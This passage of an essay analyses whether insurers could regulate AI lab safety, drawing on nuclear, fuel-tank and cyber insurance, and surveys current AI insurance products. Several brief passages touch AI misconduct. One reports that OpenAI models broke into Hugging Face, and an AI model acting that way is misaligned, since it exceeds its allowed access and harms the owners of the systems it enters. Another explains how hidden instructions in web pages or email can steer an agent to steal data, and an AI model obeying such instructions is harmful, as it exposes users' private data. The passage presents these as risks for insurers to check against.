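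- **Better lawyers:** for the same price, lawyers could control what the lab's staff write down, and halve the victims' chance of winning. This would prevent no harm and save the insurer $3 million.

The insurer would hire the lawyers first, and would then expect to pay only $3 million a year. After that, the safety measure would save it only $600,000, which is less than the measure costs, so the legal work would have made a worthwhile precaution unprofitable for the insurer.

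Strict liability would reduce this temptation. If the lab had to pay whether or not it had been careless, hiding evidence of carelessness would gain it little, and the safety measure would save the insurer the full $2 million. Lawyers could still argue about what caused the accident or how much damage it did. Laws that require companies to disclose incidents also help, because companies then have less they can hide.

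Negligence liability creates another problem if a single insurer covers the whole industry, because the insurer can lose money by improving on usual safety practice. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with its competitors. Suppose the insurer paid for research that produced a much better way to contain AI agents. Once some labs adopted it, the others might look negligent, and the insurer would have to pay the claims against them. It would do better financially to bring every lab up to the usual standard without raising it. A monopoly insurer is therefore more promising under strict liability than under negligence.

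Trout offers workers' compensation as an example of what clear liability can achieve. In the 1910s American states made employers responsible for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and insurers sent in safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though, as with British boilers, better machines and working practices may explain part of the fall.

### What holds AI labs back from taking more care

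The standard reason to make a company buy insurance is that it may have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Weil has made this central to the case for insuring AI labs, as Trout did in earlier work. But when Trout examined the labs' finances for the 2025 paper, the problem turned out to be smaller than expected.

Trout estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance in total. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, though smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, since they were losing money but might have been able to raise more from investors. These figures are from the first half of 2025 and are badly out of date, but any lab that has become richer since then would be better able to pay such a judgment itself.

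Even the largest labs still could not pay for every disaster. A company with $300 billion, for example, would be judgment-proof against a $1 trillion loss. But $20 billion of insurance would only raise the amount at stake from $300 billion to $320 billion, which would hardly change the company's behaviour.

Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only a guess about two people, but it suggests that something other than a shortage of assets is keeping labs from being more careful.

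The race between labs is the most obvious candidate. A lab has good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot inventing facts, because customers notice, but work on preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and may delay the next model. As evidence of neglect, Trout points to reports of labs rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In one survey, 70% of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should get more priority. This shows widespread concern, but not how much more the labs ought to spend.

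Charging a fair premium would not by itself slow the race between AI labs. If a lab can already pay for the harm it might cause, a fair premium only replaces an uncertain future cost with a certain one equal to its average. Trout accepts this. To slow the race, an insurer would have to set minimum safeguards, which it might be willing to do because it doesn't care which lab wins. But a lab that expects to gain hundreds of billions of dollars by being first will fight hard against any condition that slows it down, so the insurer would need a lot of power to impose one.

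An insurer that couldn't tell a careful lab from a careless one could still charge more for larger training runs and wider releases. Even this crude premium could have some effect on labs that ignore distant risks or couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. They would have to pay for some of the risk now, and might train and release less. But a careful lab would pay as much as a reckless one with similar training runs and releases, so the premium wouldn't reward care.

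Safety research has a different problem. One lab pays for it, and its competitors can often copy the results. An insurer that covered all the labs would benefit from the research at any lab that used it, much as car insurers benefit from crash tests. Trout admits that such an insurer would have little interest in an entirely new way of building AI that its customers were not using. If today's methods cannot be made safe, insurers are unlikely to finance an alternative.

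The labs also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the whole American nuclear industry suffered a backlash, including operators that had done nothing wrong. A serious accident at one AI lab could hurt every lab in the same way. Each lab would like the others to be careful, but it can save money by cutting corners itself, because its rivals would bear part of the damage from an accident. A mutual insurer would give the labs a way to check on one another.

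Finally, labs may be overconfident. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and comfortable with risk, and the founder who moves fastest may be the one who most underestimates the danger. Experience usually corrects people's misjudgments about common accidents, but nobody has much experience with catastrophes. Insurers have no better accident records for AI than the labs do, but their regulators make them plan for rare disasters and hold money in reserve, so someone at the insurer has to take the possibility seriously.

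Overconfident people also buy too little insurance, so the labs that most need an outside check are the least likely to pay for one voluntarily. Trout therefore favours requiring labs to buy it. Unless the law forbade it, the largest labs would probably meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. The lab would then be paying premiums to its own subsidiary, which would have little independence to tell it to slow down.

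## What happened when insurers policed nuclear plants, fuel tanks and computer networks?

Trout's model predicts that insurers will reduce harm most in industries that could cause rare disasters and hurt outsiders. Nuclear power fits this description well, and insurers have inspected American nuclear plants for decades. American petrol stations have also bought insurance against leaks from their underground fuel tanks, and American companies of all kinds have bought it against hacking. Insurers could easily learn a tank's age, but they found it very hard to learn whether a computer network was secure.

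### Nuclear plants

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry liability cover and promised government help with larger losses. A group of insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which still provides the cover. It is the only American pool that does, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. A plant that ANI refused to insure would therefore struggle to find another insurer.

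Engineers at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) look for risks during a plant's design, construction and operation, and recommend ways to make an accident less likely or less harmful, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. ANI's *Engineering* adds that they review unusual events at the plants, planned modifications and preparations for emergencies. The staff includes health physicists, who specialise in radiation safety, and people with experience of nuclear operations. Some stay for a long time, such as Seth Breitmaier, an ANI director who had worked there for 15 years when the insurance broker WTW interviewed him for *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026).

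ANI uses its inspectors' findings to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout takes this from *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), a dissertation by John Gudgel. The factor correlates with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, which usually keeps that index private.

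This agreement is good evidence that ANI can tell better plants from worse ones, but weaker evidence that it finds anything new. If its engineers always reached the same conclusions as the NRC's, the public might be just as safe without them. To show that ANI adds something, we would need cases where its engineers found a danger that the other inspectors had missed, or got an operator to fix one that the others had let pass.

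The surcharge is probably a weak incentive. SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a short background post, puts the average premium for a reactor site in 2022 at about $1.3 million a year. A large reactor that sold 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each would bring in $320 million. Even a surcharge that doubled the premium would cost the owner no more than about a day and a half of sales. ANI's power more likely comes from the law that requires the insurance.

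ANI's member companies also had to price a kind of accident that had hardly ever happened. Trout cites a 1981 study which found that their premiums implied serious damage to a reactor's core about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated once every 20,000 reactor-years. The 94 reactors now operating in the United States would have such an accident about every four years at the insurers' rate and about every 213 years at the government's. A 1992 study of what had actually happened found that the insurers had been closer.

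That is impressive, but a premium also includes costs and a margin for error, so the insurers may have come close partly because they were cautious. They were also careful about how much they promised to pay. ANI's members now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence, but after inflation the maximum cover is not much larger than it was in 1957.

ANI covers harm to people outside the plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies, covers damage to the plant itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC began to require cover for the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site, with a minimum of $1.06 billion.

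NEIL has its own loss-prevention department, with staff and contract nuclear engineers. If claims exceed its funds, it can charge members an extra ten times their annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. A company that paid $2 million a year could owe another $20 million because of somebody else's accident. NEIL has never used this power, but the possibility gives each company a reason to want the others inspected.

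The industry founded INPO in 1979 for much the same reason. Reddy, in an essay on nuclear insurance, argues that operators created it partly because the Price-Anderson Act could make them all help pay for one company's accident. This is plausible, but the damage Three Mile Island did to the whole industry's reputation might have been reason enough. INPO sells no insurance, so its success would not necessarily show that insurers can oversee an industry well.

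American plants have become much safer. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten while each plant has produced more energy, "in no small part thanks to insurers". It is hard to say how much credit the insurers deserve, because the NRC and INPO were inspecting the same plants and the operators had their own reasons to avoid breakdowns. The law also makes every operator buy insurance, so there are no uninsured American plants for comparison. ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO, and stays in touch with both to avoid repeating their work. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, describes the arrangement as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies.

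### Michigan closes its fuel tank fund

Underground fuel tanks are a much better comparison. Until about 1990, nearly all had a single wall of bare steel, which corroded in damp soil as boiler plates did under wet ashes. A leak could contaminate drinking water, and the cleanup could cost more than the petrol station was worth.

In 1988 the federal government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up public funds instead. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, so careless owners paid no more than careful ones. A tax on fuel covered the rest of the funds' costs.

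States could require owners to meet federal technical standards but did not always enforce that requirement. One federal official explained that owners and state legislators saw the clean-up money as an entitlement. Withholding it would also have left the pollution in the ground.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Neighbouring Indiana kept its fund throughout. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether private insurers could reduce leaks.

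The insurers charged according to the tank's age, material, construction and history. These are some of the 2004 prices from Zurich, a large insurer, for one tank with $1 million of cover:

| Age of tank | Single wall, per year | Double wall, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 16–20 years | $760–1,030 | $365–426 |
| 26–30 years | $1,450–1,690 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

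A past leak added another 10% to 20% to the premium. In 1997, one of three insurers declined to cover a typical system from 1975, with bare steel tanks and no protection against corrosion. The other two charged $3,800 and $5,610 for it, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new fibreglass system.

These prices could change an owner's decision. If a privately insured station had three single-walled tanks that were 25 years old, replacing them this year instead of next would save about $3,300 in premiums. Waiting would let the owner put off borrowing the money, which Yin and colleagues estimated was worth about $2,700 for a $100,000 job. The owner would therefore gain about $600 by replacing the tanks now. An owner in a state fund would save nothing on the fee and would do better to wait.

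The study covered about 236,000 tanks over 14 years. It counted how many sites reported a leak each year, and left out 1995 because Michigan changed its system halfway through:

| Sites with a leak, per 100 sites per year | Michigan | Illinois | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 6.51 | 5.23 | 3.62 |
| 1996–2003 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 1.84 |
| Fall | 3.95 | 2.42 | 1.77 |
| Fall as a percentage | 61% | 46% | 49% |

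(Rounding explains the small differences in the third row.)

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to replace or upgrade old tanks. To separate the effect of insurance from this general improvement, the researchers subtracted the fall in Illinois from the fall in Michigan:

*3.95 − 2.42 = 1.53 fewer leaks per 100 sites per year*

This is 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 sites, it means about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million in clean-up costs.

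The estimate depends on how one compares the two states. Michigan began with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 sites instead of 2.56. By that measure, the switch prevented 0.94 leaks per 100 sites, or about 240 a year across the state. That is still a large effect, but 40% smaller than the headline figure.

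Yin and colleagues also found that the share of petrol stations still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois, so a higher closure rate doesn't explain Michigan's extra improvement. About half of that improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout. These sites cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. The other half came from closures, which removed more of the leak-prone sites in Michigan than in Illinois.

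Some privately insured owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but it seems unlikely that enough did so to explain the result, because hiding a leak was risky. The federal penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, an insurer could cancel the cover of an owner who had lied, and a buyer would normally test the soil before taking over the site. Regulators also required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank.

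The study's main weakness is that only one state made the switch. Its margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for other changes in Michigan at about the same time. For instance, Michigan had more old tanks, so the 1998 deadline might have helped it more than its neighbours. The timing supports insurance as the cause, since Michigan's rate was higher than Illinois's in every year up to 1995 and lower in most years afterwards. Yin and colleagues called for others to repeat the study, and noted that nine more states had since closed their funds.

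Even if the result is right, it does not refute Abraham and Schwarcz, who compare insured firms with uninsured ones. Michigan's tank owners had a form of insurance both before and after 1995, but its price then began to reflect the risk. The state funds may have made owners more careless, and private insurers may then have reversed that effect. A public fund could also have charged more for old steel tanks, without private insurers.

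The improvement also did not depend on expert inspection like Hartford's. The insurers mostly needed facts that an owner could prove with paperwork, such as a tank's age and material. They gave owners a reason to use particular outside firms for leak detection and maintenance. State inspectors did much of the on-site checking, visiting 30–40% of sites in Michigan and Illinois each year.

The state could also enforce the insurance requirement fairly easily. Researchers at Duke University (2011), who also found that insurance reduced leaks from tanks, point out that a regulator can check whether an owner is insured much more easily than it can check whether the owner is managing the tank well.

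### Computer networks

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Many people in government and business hoped insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety. Insurers would learn from past claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the cyber insurance market grew but the rest of the plan failed.

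*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) begins with insurers' lack of data on cyberattacks. State laws required companies to disclose thefts of personal information, so insurers had some idea how often these happened, and the early policies mostly covered them. But companies usually did not have to report other attacks, such as espionage or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

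Cyber insurers' data also went out of date, because hackers change their methods when defenders learn to spot them. Boiler inspectors didn't have this problem with corrosion. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. This surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which asked whether a company encrypted its data, installed software updates promptly or used multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). A company could answer yes to all of these and still be vulnerable, for example because it had encrypted its data badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts. Insurers struggled to make sure that customers kept their safeguards working after the policy began.

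Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose two retailers each have sales of $100 million, and one spends an extra $500,000 a year on security. If both pay the same premium, that retailer gets no discount for the extra spending. The tank owner in Michigan, by contrast, could see how much a new tank would save on premiums.

A better assessment would have needed technical experts, whom most insurers did not employ. Schwarcz and Wolff also report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep the process light, and that insurers feared losing business to less demanding competitors. The insurer at Redcar may have kept quiet about dangerous boilers for the same reason.

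Insurers should gradually have learned from claims which safeguards worked, but the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept findings about it off the record for fear of lawsuits. Lawsuits were often the largest direct cost of a data breach. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which the average company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach.

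A court ruling made this worse. In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers, and a federal court later ordered the bank to share its investigators' report with the customers who were suing. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers responded by further limiting written reports and recommendations after a breach.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others, and found that efforts to keep an investigation of a cyberattack confidential could harm the client's long-term security. The secrecy can also affect other companies because, as *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out, the response to one attack should help others avoid similar ones. Insurers lose too, because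 their own claims records may not show which safeguards the victim had.

### How much did cyber insurers improve?

Trout agrees with much of this history but thinks insurers have begun to learn from it. Some run continuous scans with help from cloud companies, and insurers have broadly agreed to require certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. An insurer can make these a condition of cover even if it can't calculate exactly how much each one reduces the risk.

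Multi-factor authentication is the best example of insurers' influence. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. CSIS goes further and argues that underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice, because federal laws covered only a few industries. It also says the market matured without a reliable way to verify what customers were doing. Both of CSIS's claims can be true, because an insurer can persuade thousands of companies to say they use a safeguard without knowing how well they use it.

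Trout's financial evidence is less helpful on this point. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums that year, well below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Trout concludes that they had priced cyber risk fairly well overall, but accepts that this is weak evidence of how well they priced individual customers' risk. The insurers had also protected themselves with exclusions and lower limits for catastrophes.

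A falling loss ratio does not show that customers became safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims, for a loss ratio of 70%. The next year it doubles its prices and pays $80 million in claims because its customers suffer slightly more damage. Its loss ratio still falls to 40%.

Trout mostly blames the surge in ransomware on the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that loss ratios later returned to normal. On this view, insurers failed to foresee a pandemic but understood hacking reasonably well. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020. If it was already under way in 2019, the pandemic can explain only part of it.

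Simply comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would not show whether insurance prevents attacks, because of the same selection bias that affected the Manchester boiler association's records. The spread of multi-factor authentication is a reason to expect some benefit from insurance, but not a measure of its size, and other companies and governments were promoting the technology too.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that lawmakers should not wait for insurers to collect the data. The United States did not pass a law requiring reports of attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's first data breach law. They would rather have governments require AI companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards work. But a regulator can make every company report, whereas an insurer that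 asks for too much may lose the customer.

### Where AI labs fit

The three industries differ in several ways that affect an insurer's chances:

| | Nuclear plants | Fuel tanks | Computer networks | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Changes slowly | Changes slowly | Changes fast, and attackers adapt | Changes very fast |
| Loss data | Few accidents, but many inspection reports | Thousands of reported leaks | Patchy, because many victims kept quiet | Very little |
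| Policyholders | Operators of 94 working reactors | Owners of tens of thousands of sites | Companies of every size | A handful |
| Public regulator | Licenses and inspects every plant | Sets standards and inspects many sites | Covers some industries and incidents | In the US, mostly requires reports |

AI labs most resemble nuclear operators in how few they are and how much damage one might do. But ANI's engineers study reactors that change little between visits. Reddy points out that the ways a reactor can fail are also physically limited and easier to model. The engineers can also compare their conclusions with those of the NRC and INPO, while an AI insurer would often have nothing similar to check its work against.

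Labs have much less in common with petrol stations. Engineers already knew what caused tanks to leak, so insurers did not have to find out. In one Californian study, more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. An insurer could therefore set a sensible price by asking for a tank's age, without inspecting it. This may also be why competition did less harm than in cyber insurance, since asking a tank's age doesn't drive customers away. For AI, nobody has yet found a fact that is as easy to check and as closely linked to the danger.

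Insurers' record in cybersecurity is the most worrying for AI insurance, because AI labs share several of the features that caused insurers to fail there. Their technology changes quickly, some threats come from people who adapt, and outsiders often can't see what went wrong. A lab facing lawsuits would also have a reason to let its lawyers control any investigation.

Still, an insurer that could lose $500 million on a single lab could justify a far more thorough inspection than most cyber insurers made, so Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence probably applies better to the many ordinary companies that use AI than to the labs. But an insurer of labs could be under more pressure to go easy on its customers. If it insured only five labs, annoying one could lose it a fifth of its customers, whereas a cyber insurer has thousands of clients.

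The law also helped insurers of plants and tanks by requiring owners to buy cover, meet minimum safety standards and report accidents. Cyber insurers mostly lacked this help. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but it is lenient by comparison. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits fines to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. A petrol station owner could owe that much after failing to report a leak for about three months.

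## How much AI risk do insurers cover today?

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry today got into their policies by accident, whereas insurers of nuclear plants and fuel tanks chose to cover those risks and charged for them. A company's ordinary policies cover certain kinds of loss, such as injuries to customers or bad professional advice, and insurers wrote much of the wording before businesses used AI widely. If a policy neither names AI nor excludes it, the insurer may have to pay when AI causes a loss of that kind, which insurers call silent cover.

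### Cover that nobody priced

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI losses can lead to claims on older policies. A lawyer who cites court cases that a chatbot invented might claim on a professional negligence policy. An employer might claim on a crime policy if a fraudster uses a fake video of an executive to trick an employee into sending money. Either claim could fail because the people who wrote these policies probably had human mistakes and human impostors in mind.

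A cyber policy that defines "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue AI agent does. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 heads of corporate security contributed to a review of the incident. According to CSIS, the review advised companies to check how their cyber policies define the term.

Insurers dislike silent cover because they have collected no premium for it and don't know how much they have. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks. In a July report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, estimated that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells policies that explicitly cover AI, so a high figure helps its business, although researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote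 the report. A 2025 survey of 144 people at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI.

Insurers had a similar surprise after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which led to claims on policies that did not mention hacking. Lloyd's later told its insurers to make clear in their property contracts whether they covered cyber losses.

Lawsuits have made the problem more urgent. Testudo, another seller of AI insurance, calculated that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. There can't have been many in 2021, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds, but the total more than doubled in the last year.

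### Insurers write AI out

An insurer can end the uncertainty by excluding AI. Many American insurers use standard wordings from a subsidiary of Verisk, an insurance data company. Since 1 January 2026, these have included optional clauses that exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. In July, the subsidiary confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

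Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a lawsuit that alleged AI was involved, even if it wasn't. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to limit their payouts for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, explained why insurers were limiting cover by calling the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press.

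CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, the technology publication The Information found that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. An approved exclusion affects a customer only when the insurer adds it to the policy, usually at renewal, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Commissioners mainly check that insurers stay solvent and treat consumers fairly, so we can infer little from the approvals about how dangerous commissioners think AI is.

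Other insurers cover losses involving AI but cap the payout. For example, a company with $10 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of cover for such losses.

In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a table showing whether eight common types of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. The count of exclusions overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from AI risk, because many of those combinations would not be covered for any technology. For example, an employment policy would not normally pay for patent infringement, whether a person or an AI caused it.

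Exclusions remove an insurer's reason to inspect, but insurers that provided silent cover weren't inspecting for AI risks anyway. Insurers took hacking out of their general policies, then sold separate cyber policies and began asking about customers' security. AI exclusions could likewise lead to policies that involve inspection. CSIS worries about how long this could take, because the cyber market took about twenty years to mature.

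### Policies that name AI

Some insurers already sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Most buyers are deployers (companies that use AI in their own work or build products with it) rather than frontier labs.

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. It lets a company that sells an AI tool guarantee the tool's performance to customers. The seller and Munich Re agree on a measure, such as accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the tool performs worse than the agreed level. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself.

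Suppose the seller guarantees that the tool will classify 97% of applications correctly, but its accuracy gradually falls to 94% after the housing market changes, a problem called model drift. Munich Re can check for drift before and during the policy by comparing the tool's answers with the right ones. It also limits what it will pay on each guarantee and requires regular reports that could reveal a problem affecting several customers. This arrangement resembles Hartford's, but it works because both sides can define failure in advance. It would be much harder to write a guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone build a weapon.

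Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 with backing from insurers including Chaucer, which operates at Lloyd's. The policy covers losses from AI that underperforms, gets facts wrong or breaks regulations. In January 2026, Armilla raised the policy's limit to $25 million per customer. Armilla also sells product warranties that AI companies can show to business customers, and it prices these warranties partly by using published lists of AI security threats.

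AIUC insures up to $50 million of harm caused by AI agents, including false statements, leaked data and copyright infringement. It ties this cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. Hartford also wrote a standard and sold insurance, but AI companies may have an extra reason to comply with AIUC-1 because it could help them win customers.

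Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and that OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. Smaller AI companies could not make such promises credible on their own, so some bought insurance and had to adopt the safeguards the insurer required. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC and are describing their own business plan, but the incentive to adopt safeguards seems real. They also admit that nobody yet has the sophisticated risk models needed for frontier AI.

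Companies like AIUC and Armilla have a weaker motive to prevent accidents than Hartford did. Leung and colleagues class both as managing general agents, which assess customers and write policies while other insurers pay the claims. Such agents usually earn commission, sometimes with a share of the profits. They lose their business if high claims make the insurers withdraw, but they don't pay for each accident as Hartford had to.

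Other policies vary in what they cover and who can buy them. Since January 2026, Testudo has sold lawsuit cover to medium and large companies that use generative AI. AXA XL covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the material a model learns from. Its cover is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a firm that only uses ChatGPT does not qualify. In March 2026, HSB, originally a Hartford boiler insurer and now part of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses.

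In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. They may not pay that much in practice, and an extra 10% might not fund much inspection.

### Mapping the market

To see which AI threats insurers cover, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, mostly from catalogues used by computer security specialists, with 26 insurance products as they stood in May 2026. Fourteen products named AI, six were older types of policy, and six were exclusions or expected exclusions.

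Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports. AI models helped them find sources but did not make the final decisions. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if that didn't settle it, they chose the more cautious answer.

| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share where insurers took a position |
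|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no clear position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The researchers describe the 52.7% as an upper limit because of how they counted coverage. If an insurer's website said that a product covered hallucination (an AI system stating something false), they counted it as covered, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat most claims. The figure therefore doesn't show that insurers cover about half of AI risk.

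The count also doesn't reflect how much of each product is sold. AIUC, a start-up, accounts for 44 combinations in the "covers" row. Verisk's exclusions account for only three in the "excludes" row, although any American insurer that uses Verisk's wordings can adopt them. Counting policies or dollars would probably make coverage look much more limited.

The study is more useful for showing which AI risks insurers cover. Nine products covered copyright and other intellectual property claims, and eight covered hallucination. None covered the combined losses if one widely used model failed and many companies claimed at once.

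Insurance coverage does not closely match reported AI incidents. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused none of the incidents, and only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Part of the mismatch may come from the records, since a tool that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure it.

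The study suggests that insurers could easily inspect whether an AI agent can see private data, read material from strangers and send information out. An agent with all three abilities is open to data theft, because a stranger can hide instructions in a web page or email and the agent may follow them. Filters catch about 95% of known tricks, which still leaves a determined attacker plenty of chances. The only certain defence is to remove one of the three abilities.

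An insurer could check for this combination much as Michigan's insurers checked the age of fuel tanks. Leung and colleagues recommend that insurers do so when deciding whom to insure, but found no sign in public materials that insurers charged directly for the risk. This check would help with one kind of theft from companies that use agents, but an insurer could not use it to determine whether a lab's next model was dangerous.

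None of the AI insurance products in the study has a full public claims record, so we cannot tell whether insurers priced them well or whether inspected customers had fewer accidents.

### What the labs have

Much less is publicly known about the frontier labs' own insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Semafor noted that the report's sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million the imaginary lab bought, and far less than OpenAI might owe if it lost several of its largest lawsuits.

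OpenAI also considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money and discussed creating a captive, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a republished Financial Times article. CSIS says Anthropic has reportedly explored a captive too. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber and online-platform risks, though CSIS does not say whether Google's covers its AI models.

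A captive insurer isn't independent of the lab that owns it, but it might lead to independent inspection. Captives often buy reinsurance for part of their risk, and the reinsurer would have its own money at stake and a reason to examine the lab. There is little public sign that this has happened.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from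 lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Sellers also notes that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for insuring its directors and officers, and uncapped promises to reimburse others.

These sums put the labs' cover, and the policies for deployers, beside some AI losses and claims:

| Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|
| C$812 | Air Canada's loss over its chatbot's false information |
| $25 million | Engineering firm Arup's loss to fraudsters who faked its executives on video |
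| $25 million | Armilla's limit per customer |
| $50 million | AIUC's limit per customer |
| $110 million | A solar company's claim against Google over false statements in its AI search summaries |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors |

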